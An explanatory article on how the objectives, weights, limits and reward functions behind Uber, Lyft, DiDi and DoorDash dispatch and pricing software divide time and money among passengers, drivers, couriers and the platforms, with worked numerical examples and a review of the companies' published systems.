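# Who gains and who loses from the objectives of ride-hailing, delivery and pricing algorithms

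## What do dispatch and pricing algorithms decide?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber, Lyft and China's DiDi, and delivery companies such as DoorDash, are known as platforms. Their apps connect customers with drivers, who carry passengers, and couriers, who deliver food and parcels. Most drivers and couriers are independent contractors who log in when they like and receive job offers on a phone. Software quotes the price, picks the driver and works out the pay. It is designed to make some number, called the algorithm's objective, as large or as small as possible. The objective might be the minutes that passengers spend waiting or the dollars that drivers earn, and the choice strongly affects who gets what.

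### One ride and one meal

*Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) divides the software behind a ride into five modules: pricing, matching, repositioning, routing and, for shared rides, pooling. Pricing comes first, when a passenger enters a destination and the app shows a price. Uber starts from the trip's expected distance and duration, and raises the price when requests outnumber drivers. According to Uber's *Marketplace Factors That Might Affect Pricing*, in certain cities it also moves the price of a particular route up or down based on past demand and price elasticity (how many passengers drop out when the price rises).

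Once the passenger accepts, the matching algorithm picks a driver. In its privacy notice for drivers and couriers, Uber (2026) lists the driver's location, the distance to the passenger, the destination, traffic and historical data among the factors. In some markets, the historical data include whether the driver and passenger have reported a bad experience with each other.

The driver then sees an offer, with pay that is calculated separately. In some cities Uber pays a base fare plus a rate per minute and per mile, which a driver can check with a calculator. In others it shows an "upfront fare", a single amount based on driving conditions, demand and other factors. If the driver accepts, routing software gives directions to the pickup and then the destination. By then, travel-time estimates have already helped determine the price and which driver gets the offer.

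A platform may assign a driver's next job before the current one ends. Lyft often does this while a passenger is still in the car, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). Platforms may also suggest that a driver with no job lined up go to a busier area. Drivers can usually ignore the suggestion, so platforms often offer a bonus for following it.

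When a trip ends, the passenger pays, the driver gets the promised amount and the platform keeps the rest. The platform's share of the payment is called the take rate. If the passenger pays $20 and the driver receives $14, the take rate is 30 per cent. Uber's first drivers, in 2010, paid a fixed percentage. Today, according to Uber's *Rider price and driver fare*, the passenger's price is separate from the driver's pay, and Uber's service fee is the difference between the two, which varies from trip to trip. There is no fee when the passenger pays no more than the driver earns. Uber excludes tips, tolls and certain taxes and surcharges from this calculation, and including them gives a different take rate for the same trip.

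A food order adds a kitchen. Weinstein (2021), in *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash’s Dispatch Problem*, followed one order through the company's dispatch system. The software first lists couriers who are nearby and free, or soon will be, along with other orders that the same courier could carry. Machine-learning models predict when the food will be ready, how long the courier will need to drive, park and collect it, and how likely each courier is to accept. A scoring function trades the courier's time against the speed of delivery, and an optimisation program picks the best set of offers across the whole market. Sometimes it holds an order back, because a better-placed courier will soon be free or because the courier would otherwise stand at the counter. If the courier declines the offer, the search starts again. (DoorDash's word for giving one courier several orders is "batching",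 which is easy to confuse with batch matching, a method for choosing pairs.)

### Why the nearest driver is often the wrong one

Giving each passenger the closest free driver as soon as the request comes in can make total pickup times longer. Azagirre and colleagues show this with two drivers and two passengers. At 6:00 Passenger 1 asks for a ride, with Driver A three minutes away and Driver B two. At 6:01 Passenger 2 asks for one, five minutes from Driver B and ten from Driver A. If Driver B has already been sent to Passenger 1, Driver A must take Passenger 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes of driving in total. Sending Driver A to Passenger 1 and Driver B to Passenger 2 would take eight.

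| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Total pickup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each request at once | Driver B, 2 minutes | Driver A, 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Wait, then pair together | Driver A, 3 minutes | Driver B, 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

Batch matching applies the approach in the second row at scale. Every few seconds, the software gathers all open requests and free drivers and chooses the pairings together. Uber also uses this method and says it aims to lower the average wait. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives a similar example, in which waiting time falls from 11 minutes to 8.

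Even in this four-person example, Passenger 1 and Driver B lose. Passenger 1 waits three minutes for a driver instead of two, plus the minute before Passenger 2 appeared, which the total of eight leaves out. (Real batches last seconds, so this extra wait is small.) Driver B travels five minutes to a pickup instead of two, while Driver A saves seven. Few people would object to this trade-off, which follows from counting everyone's minutes equally.

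In general form, the software gives every possible pair of passenger *i* and driver *j* a score, *w*, and sets *a* to 1 if it pairs them and to 0 if it does not. It then solves:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\,a_{i,j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i} a_{i,j}\le 1\ \text{for every driver } j,\quad \sum_{j} a_{i,j}\le 1\ \text{for every passenger } i$$

The software finds the pairings with the highest total score, with at most one passenger per driver and at most one driver per passenger. Methods for solving this problem date from the 1950s, but the platform has to choose the score. Suppose it is 15 minus the pickup time in minutes. The hasty pairing above then scores 13 + 5 = 18 and the patient one 12 + 10 = 22, so the software picks the patient one. But if a passenger's only available driver is 16 minutes away, that pair scores −1, and the software leaves the passenger without a car.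 If the platform changes the 15 to 20, the passenger gets a ride, and the driver has to travel 16 minutes to the pickup.

### Three places to set a goal

A score based on pickup time ignores where the trip will leave the driver. Some newer systems account for this with reinforcement learning, in which software receives a number, called the reward, after each event and adjusts its choices to accumulate more of it. In Lyft's system, the reward is the driver's dollar earnings from a trip, and zero for idle time. The software uses many trips to build a value function, an estimate of the future reward a driver will collect from a given place and time. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who log in at 7 a.m. in Oakland, California. If one goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is the average, $225. A trip that ends where the driver can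 expect high earnings is therefore worth more than its fare.

When an objective has more than one term, each term has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a DoorDash system whose reward has two terms, both counted as losses: the time from order to drop-off, and the time the courier spends beyond a direct trip from restaurant to customer. If delivery time had a weight of 3 and courier time a weight of 1, the software would use up to three extra minutes of a courier's time to deliver an order one minute sooner.

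A platform sets goals like these in the reward its software learns from, the score its matching step maximises, and the business metrics its managers check before launching a new version. These goals may not match. Lyft and DoorDash both collect the metrics through switchback experiments, in which they turn the new version on and off for a whole area by time slot and compare the slots. They switch the whole area at once because drivers in the same city affect one another's results.

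| | Lyft (Azagirre and colleagues) | DoorDash (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in learning | Driver's earnings from the trip, zero while idle | Delivery time and extra courier time, both as losses |
| Score in matching | Extra earnings that the trip brings the driver in the long run | Existing dispatch score, with an adjustable weight on delivery speed |
| Main results of the live test | Requests with no driver, passenger cancellations, five-star ratings, revenue | Courier time per delivery, courier waiting at the restaurant, share of orders combined, delivery time, share more than 20 minutes late |

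Lyft's software learns from driver earnings, but none of the four results in the Lyft paper is a driver's hourly pay. Azagirre and colleagues mention higher earnings opportunities, which they link to the millions of additional rides. Wu and colleagues found that couriers spent slightly less time on each delivery, but give no figure for courier earnings. Either company may well track pay internally, but a version of its software that lowered pay could have passed a test based only on the published metrics.

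### Who wants what

Passengers want a low price, a short wait and a car that turns up. Drivers and couriers want good hourly earnings, counting the time they spend waiting for work. They also want to know what a job pays before they take it, and to get home unhurt. The platform wants to earn a margin on each trip and to increase the number of trips, but these goals conflict because lower prices bring more trips and reduce the margin. Restaurants want the food to leave when it is ready. The traffic also affects people who don't use these services. Qin and colleagues cite an estimate that ride-hailing vehicles in one large city were vacant as much as 41 per cent of the time.

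Passengers, drivers and the platform want many of the same things. A shorter drive to the pickup benefits all three, and Uber describes its matching in this way. Azagirre and colleagues also report gains for all three, but they say this is rare and trade-offs are the norm. For example, a temporary price rise during a shortage makes rides more reliable for those who can pay but deters others. A longer matching window allows better pairings, but passengers wait longer to be assigned a driver.

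An algorithm can count workers' pay as a gain or as an expense. Lyft's matching software is designed to increase driver earnings. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes a planning system that minimises delivery time within a budget, and the cost of couriers, including bonuses, counts against that budget.

Drivers' preferences can also conflict. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that when Uber tried upfront fares in 24 US cities, some drivers liked seeing more about a trip before accepting it, while others complained of lower pay. Giving more weight to fast delivery may also put couriers at more risk. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, lists delivery deadlines, ratings and algorithmic incentives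 among the sources of danger in platform work.

### The hours that nobody pays for

Standby time is the time a driver or courier spends logged in and available but without a job. Each extra driver on standby shortens the next passenger's wait, which benefits the passenger and the platform but leaves the other drivers with fewer trips each. If the platform pays only for trips, the extra driver adds nothing to its wage bill, and an objective with no term for standby time assigns those hours no cost. Standby time still costs the platform something, because drivers who wait too long go home, and DoorDash pays bonuses to bring couriers out at busy times. But the platform bears that cost late and indirectly, while the driver bears the unpaid hour at once.

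Feng and colleagues define utilisation as active time divided by online time, or the share of logged-in time that a worker spends on jobs. The figure depends on when a job is counted as starting. Wu and colleagues count a courier's time as active from the moment the courier accepts a job, so it includes the drive to the restaurant and the wait at the counter.

An hourly pay figure means little until we know which hours it includes. Protect App-Based Drivers & Services (2025), an industry campaign, put average earnings in California in 2023 at $37.40 an hour including tips. Berkeley Research Group (2025), the consultancy that produced the figure, counted only the time between accepting a job and finishing it. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, writes that unpaid time on platforms can amount to 40 per cent of working time.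 At that share, $37.40 per hour on jobs would become $22.44 per hour logged in. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (2024), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that California's couriers earned $11.43 an hour with tips in January 2022, using a measure meant for comparison with employees' wages. The two studies cover different years and workers and use different methods, so the gap between their figures does not measure standby time.

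### Who decides, and who can see?

In the systems that Lyft and DoorDash have described, the platform's own staff decide how much a courier's minute counts against a customer's, or a driver's standby hour against a passenger's wait. Wu and colleagues say they set the weight on delivery time in their reward at 0.9 because it produced a balanced mix of choices, where the software might otherwise have favoured combining orders or speed too heavily. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it does not address what a courier's time is worth, and the paper mentions no courier, customer or restaurant who had a say.

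Uber's notice to drivers lists the factors that affect matching and pay, but not how much weight each one carries. Drivers' unions have accused the company of using its pricing algorithm to gradually push pay down, and they want more transparency, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO admits pricing algorithm uses behavioural patterns*. Uber has called claims about the algorithm "categorically false". Outsiders can't see the weights, so they would struggle to determine who is right.

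In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 193, the first international treaty devoted to platform work. According to De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, platforms must tell workers that automated systems monitor them or generate decisions about their work, and how far those systems affect their working conditions. Workers can also ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their access to work. These duties do not explicitly include disclosing the weights an algorithm uses. Subasinghe argues that a protective reading of the treaty would cover the parameters of the pay calculation, but concedes that the treaty does not directly address pay for waiting time. Much therefore depends on the laws that ratifying countries write, including whether those laws let drivers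 find out how much weight the software gives their time relative to passengers' time.

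## How does a weight decide who gains and who loses?

A dispatch objective with several terms is usually a weighted sum. For each possible decision, the software multiplies every quantity it tracks, such as minutes of waiting or dollars of pay, by that quantity's weight and adds up the results. With two quantities, *x* and *y*, the score is:

$$\text{score} = w_x\,x + w_y\,y$$

Only the ratio between the weights affects the decision, because doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves the best option the same. The ratio works as an exchange rate that sets how much of one quantity the software will give up for one more unit of the other. When *x* is a passenger's time and *y* is a driver's pay, the ratio sets how much pay the driver can lose for each minute the passenger saves.

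### A worked example

A hypothetical platform wants short pickups but also wants its drivers to earn similar amounts over a day. Trip 1 pays the driver $30 and Trip 2 pays $10. Driver A has already earned $120 today, and Driver B $60. The software can pair the drivers with the trips in two ways.

| | A takes Trip 1, B takes Trip 2 | A takes Trip 2, B takes Trip 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger 1 waits | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
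| Passenger 2 waits | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total pickup time | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Driver A's earnings today | $150 | $130 |
| Driver B's earnings today | $70 | $90 |
| Gap between the drivers | $80 | $40 |

Suppose the objective is to minimise the total pickup minutes plus *m* times the gap in dollars. The first pairing then scores 7 + 80*m* and the second 10 + 40*m*. The two are equal when 40*m* = 3, or *m* = 0.075 minutes per dollar. Driver A gets the $30 trip if *m* is below that value, and Driver B gets it if *m* is above.

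At a weight of 0.075, the software will add up to 4.5 seconds of pickup time to narrow the pay gap between Driver A and Driver B by a dollar. Moving one dollar of pay from A to B narrows the gap by two dollars, so the software will add up to nine seconds for each dollar it moves. The two figures are easy to confuse, so anyone who publishes or disputes a weight has to say exactly what its units measure.

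The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The second pairing adds three minutes overall, but Passenger 1 waits four minutes longer and Passenger 2 waits one minute less. Driver A loses $20 and Driver B gains it. If the fares are the same either way, the platform loses nothing. Passenger 1 therefore bears most of the burden of a more equal split between two drivers, and has no way of knowing it. This happens because changing that ride narrows the gap between the drivers with the least added waiting, not because the platform singled out Passenger 1.

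In this example, the outcome stays the same as *m* rises from 0.01 to 0.07, then reverses at 0.08. A real city has thousands of these choices an hour, each with its own threshold, so a slightly higher weight changes the outcome of a few more. The platform can see the effect in its averages, but a driver can't see it in a single offer.

### Compromises that no weight will pick

The first pairing has shorter pickups and the second has a smaller gap. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one quantity means worsening another. A pairing with 11 minutes of driving and a $90 gap would be off the frontier, because both of the others have less driving and a smaller gap. Engineers can discard it without favouring anyone, but they use the weights to choose between points on the frontier, and that choice always favours someone.

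A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a point on the frontier, but there are some points it can never pick. Take three ways of dividing a benefit between two parties: (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are on the frontier. If the first party has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the scores are:

$$10w,\qquad 4,\qquad 10(1-w)$$

Whatever *w* is, either the first score or the last is at least 5, so (4, 4) never wins. *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Milan, calls the solutions that a weighted sum can find "supported", so (4, 4) is unsupported. If the compromise were (6, 6), it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

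A platform could reasonably object to (4, 4), because alternating between the two extremes would give each party an average of 5. Dispatch software makes enough decisions to alternate, so two drivers who take turns getting the good trip would both end up better off than if they compromised every time. But this only works if the turns really do alternate and the outcomes average out, which they may not for a passenger who is stranded at midnight and gets a quick pickup the next week.

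Other formulas can pick (4, 4). One maximises the smaller of the two results, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the extremes. Another maximises their product, which is 16 for the compromise and 0 for the extremes. *Scalarization via utility functions* (2024) proves that formulas from these families can reach any point on the frontier, given the right parameters. Some fairness formulas from research work this way. They allow a wider choice of outcomes, but somebody still has to choose one by setting the parameters.

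### Hard limits have a price

Instead of weighing long pickups against other things, a platform can ban them, for example with a rule that no pickup may take more than 15 minutes. Such a limit can imply a weight even though it states none. A lecture in Stanford's *Convex Optimization I* explains that software can either be forbidden to exceed a limit or be allowed to exceed it with a penalty for the excess. For linear problems, Iancu's *Duality* (2024) explains, the right penalty gives exactly the same best value as the limit. Economists call that penalty a shadow price, and it equals the amount the objective would gain if the limit were one unit looser.

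In the two-driver example, if *m* is 0.1, the first pairing scores 15 and the second 14. Lower is better, so the software chooses the second and Driver B gets the $30 trip. Suppose a rule then limits pickups to five minutes. Driver B is six minutes from Passenger 1, so the software has to choose the first pairing instead. Allowing one more minute would improve the score by 1, which is the rule's shadow price. The rule saves Passenger 1 four minutes but costs Driver B $20. If *m* were 0.05, the software would choose the first pairing even without the rule, so the shadow price would be zero.

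According to Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a large shadow price means that tightening the limit will cost a lot, and a small one means that loosening it will gain little. The price of one rule can therefore vary a great deal within a city. Where every pickup takes four minutes, a 15-minute limit costs nothing. In an outer suburb at 3 a.m., it may leave people without a ride. A fixed weight keeps the exchange rate constant and lets waiting times vary, while a fixed limit caps the waiting time and lets the exchange rate vary from street to street. (The exact match between limits and charges holds for linear problems. Many dispatch choices are all-or-nothing, so there it may be only approximate.)

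A budget is also a hard limit. In DoorDash's planning system, the shadow price of the courier budget is the delivery time that one more dollar would save. Whoever sets the budget therefore sets a dollar value on customers' time, perhaps without seeing a weight.

### Settings that act as weights

Much of the trade-off can sit in settings that nobody calls weights. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, a paper on DiDi's dispatch system, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) give each possible pair of driver and passenger a score of this form:

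$$E = p\,\big[\,w_1\,(\text{fare})^* + w_2\,(\gamma V_{\text{destination}} - V_{\text{here}})^* - w_3\,(\text{penalty})^*\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the estimated chance that the trip will be completed, *V* is the value function, and the penalty might be the distance to the pickup. The asterisks mark terms that the software has rescaled. The three *w*s are ordinary weights, but other parts of the formula also affect who gets what.

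The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks future reward. Suppose one trip pays $20 and ends where the driver can expect another $10, while a second pays $14 and ends where the driver can expect $18. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second trip is worth more ($30.20 against $29), but with a factor of 0.5, the first trip is worth more ($25 against $23). A higher factor helps drivers over the rest of their shift but moves passengers bound for quiet districts down the ranking, while a lower factor favours passengers whose trips pay well now.

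DiDi's system, like Lyft's, assigns a reward of zero when a driver is idle. Discounting still lowers a location's estimated value each time a driver there goes without a match. But the software counts only the missed fares from an idle hour, not the driver's fuel, fatigue or the value of their time. A zero reward therefore discourages standby time less than a penalty for each idle minute would.

Rescaling also changes exchange rates, though less obviously. Fares are measured in currency and pickup distances in metres, so if they were added directly, whichever had the bigger numbers would dominate. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues subtract each term's recent average, divide by its typical spread and pass the result through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This makes the weights easier to compare and perhaps to reuse in other cities, but a weight of 0.5 then has no fixed value in dollars.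 If the spread of fares doubles, an extra dollar on an average fare counts about half as much as before, even though the weights are the same.

The curve also flattens extremes. When a pickup goes from average to one spread above average, the penalty term rises by about 0.23. Going from three spreads above to four adds the same distance but raises the penalty by only 0.03, about an eighth as much. This rescaling works against a passenger who already faces an exceptionally long wait, because making a very bad pickup worse barely changes the penalty.

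Filters remove some driver-passenger pairs before the software compares scores. DiDi's filter drops any pair whose estimated chance of completing the trip is below a threshold, because a cancelled trip wastes the driver's journey to the pickup. This helps drivers and most passengers, but leaves fewer options for passengers whose trips seem likely to be cancelled. The software adjusts the threshold to maximise the completion rate (the share of requests that end in a finished trip) plus 0.1 times the answer rate (the share that a driver accepts). Under this published formula, one percentage point of completion rate counts as much as ten points of answer rate.

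Platforms can also filter matches by distance, and having no limit can be worse for everybody. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025), a mathematical study, finds that sending the nearest driver with no maximum radius, or with an arbitrary one, can leave a market stuck with long pickup times. A carefully chosen radius may therefore reduce the overall burden, not just shift it from one person to another.

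Batch length also affects who gains and who loses time. DiDi runs its matching every two seconds, so a passenger whose request arrives at a random moment waits one second on average for the next round. If the interval were 30 seconds, the average would be 15. The longer interval would help drivers and passengers who would otherwise be matched over a long distance, but passengers with a free driver nearby would mostly wait longer. If the score counts only pickup time, this extra wait has a weight of zero.

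Anything the objective leaves out also has a weight of zero. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) make this point about self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. If a reward includes progress towards the destination but not passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake sharply. In ride-hailing, the missing quantity can be drivers' pay. *Learn to Earn* (2020) used a simulation to compare software that maximises driver earnings with software that maximises the number of passengers served. The second version received +1 for each pickup and −1 for each unsuccessful wait, so fares did not count. It served more passengers, but drivers' average earnings per ride could be more than a dollar lower, perhaps because the additional rides left drivers in worse places for their next trip. The difference shrank as the number of drivers grew but did not disappear.

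A quantity that the objective omits may still improve if it moves together with one that the objective includes. Shorter pickups, for example, save fuel even if the objective has no term for fuel. But when speed and safety conflict, an objective that rewards fast delivery and has no term for crashes will favour speed.

### Who picks the numbers?

The engineers who write the code settle these questions to some extent. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published rewards for self-driving cars how they had designed those rewards. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the software drove.

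This method can produce exchange rates that nobody intended. For nine of the published rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how far a car would have to travel per collision for driving to score higher than staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one was for a racing video game, where unsafe driving hardly matters. Probably none of the researchers who designed these rewards would have chosen that standard if they had seen it in kilometres. The study is about cars, and dispatch engineers may work more carefully, but anyone who knows the weights and units of a dispatch objective can do the same conversion in dollars and minutes.

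Engineers may also use another program to tune the weights. DiDi's team used one that searched in a simulator for the weights that maximised a chosen goal, such as total driver income. The important decision is then which goal to set. Total driver income takes no account of how the money is divided, so a program that maximises it will choose weights that cause one driver a large loss if they bring another a slightly larger gain. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues write that business constraints also required several minor variations when the system was tested in real cities, including special treatment for new drivers and for orders that had already waited a long time.

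Interviews with platform staff give some idea of how such constraints arise. *Revisiting Worker-Centered Design* (Ma, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research with designers from eight platforms in five countries. Some designers cared a great deal about couriers, in some cases because they had grown up in union families, and almost all did frontline work to understand the job. But they had limited power. In one case, designers noticed that couriers used the app differently by day and by night, but product managers set the issue aside to prioritise new features. Ma and colleagues describe companies' priorities as always driven by profit. *Beyond Riding* (2025), a study of how passengers engage with drivers' work, cites research by Ma and colleagues as evidence of a conflict between designers' moral identities and their employers' business objectives.

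These designers work on apps and services, and Ma and colleagues do not report who sets the numbers in a dispatch objective. Their findings make it plausible, though only by inference, that product managers make the final decision on those numbers too. The role of finance staff is even less clear.

Competition can also shift the balance towards couriers. The designers in the interviews said that platforms neglected couriers' needs because they could always find more couriers among migrants in Europe and cheap labour in China. In 2025 the e-commerce company JD entered food delivery in China and offered couriers social welfare benefits to attract them. Its rivals had to follow, although Ma and colleagues say that they did so unevenly. Customers push the other way. When Chinese platforms cancelled fines for late deliveries or gave couriers more flexibility, office workers with short lunch breaks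 complained on social media, and some called a delay of 10 to 15 minutes unacceptable.

The law can set, or try to set, limits on a weight. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for trips, which gives them a claim to the minimum wage for standby time. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, report that Uber has made some changes but still pays only for the trip and the drive to the pickup. Designers in the interviews said platforms responded similarly to European rules on data and accessibility, often asking them for quick, formal changes that did no more than meet the legal requirements.

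## What have ride-hailing companies published about their dispatch objectives?

In accounts published in 2022, 2023 and 2025, DiDi, Lyft and Uber each described a dispatch system that they tested on real trips and then put into everyday use. The systems are closely related, and each uses a value function to help decide who gets which trip. Zhiwei Qin is an author of both the DiDi and Lyft papers, and Soheil Sadeghi, who co-wrote Uber's account, appears to be the lead author of DiDi's. All three companies report that drivers and passengers gained, and readers can partly check this against the details they published.

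### DiDi: one formula, very different weights

DiDi fully deployed its system in one major international city in late December 2021. The system uses the pair score given earlier, which is the chance that the trip goes ahead multiplied by the weighted fare and future value minus a weighted penalty for factors such as pickup distance. When Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues halved and doubled all prices in a simulator, rescaling these terms kept the results much steadier than adding the raw numbers did.

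DiDi's tuning program chose the weights by running simulations on the company's own data. The weights on fare and future value always add up to 1, and every weight moves in a straight line from a start-of-day value to an end-of-day value. The program found these weights for two unnamed cities:

| Weight on | City I, start of day | City I, end of day | City II, start of day | City II, end of day |
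|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 0.430 | 0.008 | 0.760 | 0.190 |
| Future value | 0.570 | 0.992 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Pickup distance (penalty) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 0.550 |

In both cities, the software shifts weight from fares to future value during the day. The value function starts at zero and its estimates improve as trips come in, so the software relies on them more later in the day. A passenger making the same cheap trip to a busy area therefore ranks better in the evening than in the morning.

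The penalty on pickup distance is more than a hundred times as large in City II as in City I. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues link this to cancellations, which are more common in City II and more likely when the driver is far away.

These weights imply roughly how much better a destination must be to make up for a longer pickup. If two pairs late in the day have the same fare and the same chance of going ahead, a destination only 0.4 per cent of a typical spread better than average makes up for a pickup a whole spread longer than average in City I. In City II, the destination has to be 65 per cent of a spread better.

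### Does patience cost a passenger time?

City I differs in how often the company loses a trip because the pickup is long. Waiting there is presumably not a hundred times less unpleasant. The system therefore seems to count a passenger's wait mainly when it might cost the company a fare, although Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

Multiplying by the chance of completion has a similar effect. Suppose two passengers want equally valuable trips, and one available driver is near while the other is far away. The patient passenger has a 95 per cent chance of travelling with the near driver and a 93 per cent chance with the far one. The impatient passenger has a 95 per cent chance with the near driver but only 60 per cent with the far one. Sending the near driver to the impatient passenger produces 1.88 trips on average, compared with 1.55 for the opposite pairing. The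 software would therefore make the patient passenger wait longer, provided its cancellation model predicts the difference between the two passengers.

DiDi's results can't show whether patient passengers waited longer under the new system. In the simulations, the company compared the system with software that minimised total pickup distance. It judged all its tests by driver income, the share of requests that ended in a finished trip, and the share that a driver accepted. All three measures would look fine if patient passengers waited longer but still travelled.

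The effect may also be small. The weights come from a simulator, and the paper does not establish that any city's dispatch system used them. Better-placed drivers could shorten pickups for everyone. DiDi also added special rules for orders that had already waited a very long time.

### DiDi's live test

For two weeks, DiDi alternated a limited version of the new system with its standard one every three hours in five cities.

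| | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City I | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% | 4.5 million |
| City II | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% | 6.1 million |
| City IV | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% | 1.0 million |
| City V | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% | 0.5 million |
| City VI | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% | 0.2 million |
| Weighted average | +1.34% | +0.42% | +0.30% | |

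The reported 1.3 per cent gain in driver income is an average weighted by each city's sample size, so Cities I and II account for 86 per cent of it. A plain average of the five cities would be about 0.6 per cent. City V did worse on every measure. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that a short-sighted method already works well in small cities, where drivers and requests are sparse.

The paper describes "driver income" as proportional to the total value of completed trips, so the figure shows drivers earning more only if they keep the same share of the fares.

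After the full launch, DiDi compared the city with others nearby and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 per cent in a mixture of the usual measures, which the researchers anonymised for business reasons. So outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement went to drivers and how much to passengers.

The paper gives another objective, the completion rate plus 0.1 times the answer rate, for the filter that removes pairs likely to end in a cancellation. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues shorten completion rate to CR, but in one passage they spell out CR as "cancellation rate", which is almost certainly a slip because it would reward the software for cancelled trips. They call the formula tentative and explain in an appendix that DiDi could not deploy the filter at scale because its infrastructure had no simple way to supply the necessary feedback. DiDi therefore probably never used the ten-to-one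 weighting of completions over answers in a live market.

### Lyft: earnings or fares?

Lyft started its project in early 2020, tested the system in 2021 and launched it in all its ride-hailing areas late that year. The 2023 paper by Azagirre and colleagues scores a trip by its "advantage", the extra money that a driver can expect from taking it:

$$\text{advantage} = r + (1-p)\,\big(\gamma^{d}\,V_{\text{destination}} - V_{\text{here}}\big)$$

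Here *r* is the expected reward from the trip, *p* is the chance of a cancellation, *V* is the value function, γ is the discount factor and *d* is the length of the trip. The software discounts the value of a trip's destination more when the trip is longer.

Suppose a driver is in Oakland at 7 a.m., where the value is $225, and every trip has a 10 per cent chance of cancellation. A $30 trip to a quiet suburb, with a value of $200 after discounting, has an expected reward of $27 but also an expected loss of $22.50 in later earnings, so its advantage is $4.50. A $20 trip to a place with a value of $225 after discounting has an advantage of $18, so the driver is better off taking it.

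The formula has no separate term for the passenger's wait. A long pickup can lower the score by raising the chance of a cancellation, or by taking up the driver's time if Lyft counts the drive to the pickup in *d*. As at DiDi, the wait may otherwise have little effect on the score if the passenger is unlikely to cancel.

In describing Lyft's dispatch software, Azagirre and colleagues define the reward as the driver's dollar earnings in one passage and as the trip fare in another. The difference hardly matters under a fixed commission. If drivers keep 75 per cent of every fare, software that maximises total fares also maximises total driver earnings. But when a platform sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, a trip can bring in a high fare and pay the driver little. Software that learns from fares would then steer drivers towards the passengers who spend the most, even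 if its designers described its goal as higher driver earnings.

Lyft ran a month-long switchback experiment in every region where it operates. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the team randomly assigned a time slot to the new or old system, gave the next slot to the other, and reversed the schedule the following week. The team discarded data from around each switch because drivers stay for a while where the previous system sent them. Most measures took two or three hours to settle, so the slots had to last more than four hours.

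This is a careful way to measure averages for a city. It is less suited to measuring effects on individual drivers, because a driver on a long shift may work under both systems on the same day.

Under the new system, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent, passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at more than $30 million a year. There is no matching figure for drivers' earnings. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), an article from the business school where the co-author Sébastien Martin teaches, mentions "a corresponding increase in drivers' earnings" but not its size.

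Lyft designed the system during the pandemic to cope with a long shortage of drivers, which may have improved its results. Azagirre and colleagues note that sending the nearest driver works especially badly when few are available. The 13 per cent may not carry over to a city with many idle drivers, where the software would have fewer failed requests to prevent. Lyft has kept revising its matching since then, so the formula may have changed.

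### Uber: a reward without a unit

Lyft's team built its value function from simple factors such as area, time and vehicle type, while Uber chose a deep neural network. Lyft's team also considered deep networks, which can capture more complicated patterns, but judged them not transparent enough for such a critical part of the business.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, posted on 2 July 2025, describes a system running in more than 400 cities. Uber retrains the system's network every week on completed trips and drivers' idle time. If the network's predictions become less accurate, the matching software automatically gives them less weight. The influence of a driver's future prospects can therefore change without anyone deciding to change it, so a single published weight would not fully describe it.

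Uber gives idle time a reward of zero, as DiDi and Lyft do. The reward for a completed trip is less clear. Uber's engineers write of rewards "in the shape of utilization and throughput", but they never give a unit. If each trip earned one point, the software would assign more value to places where drivers can complete many short trips. If the reward were minutes with a passenger, it would assign more value to places where long trips start. If the reward were in dollars, it would be unclear whose dollars they were, as with Lyft's.

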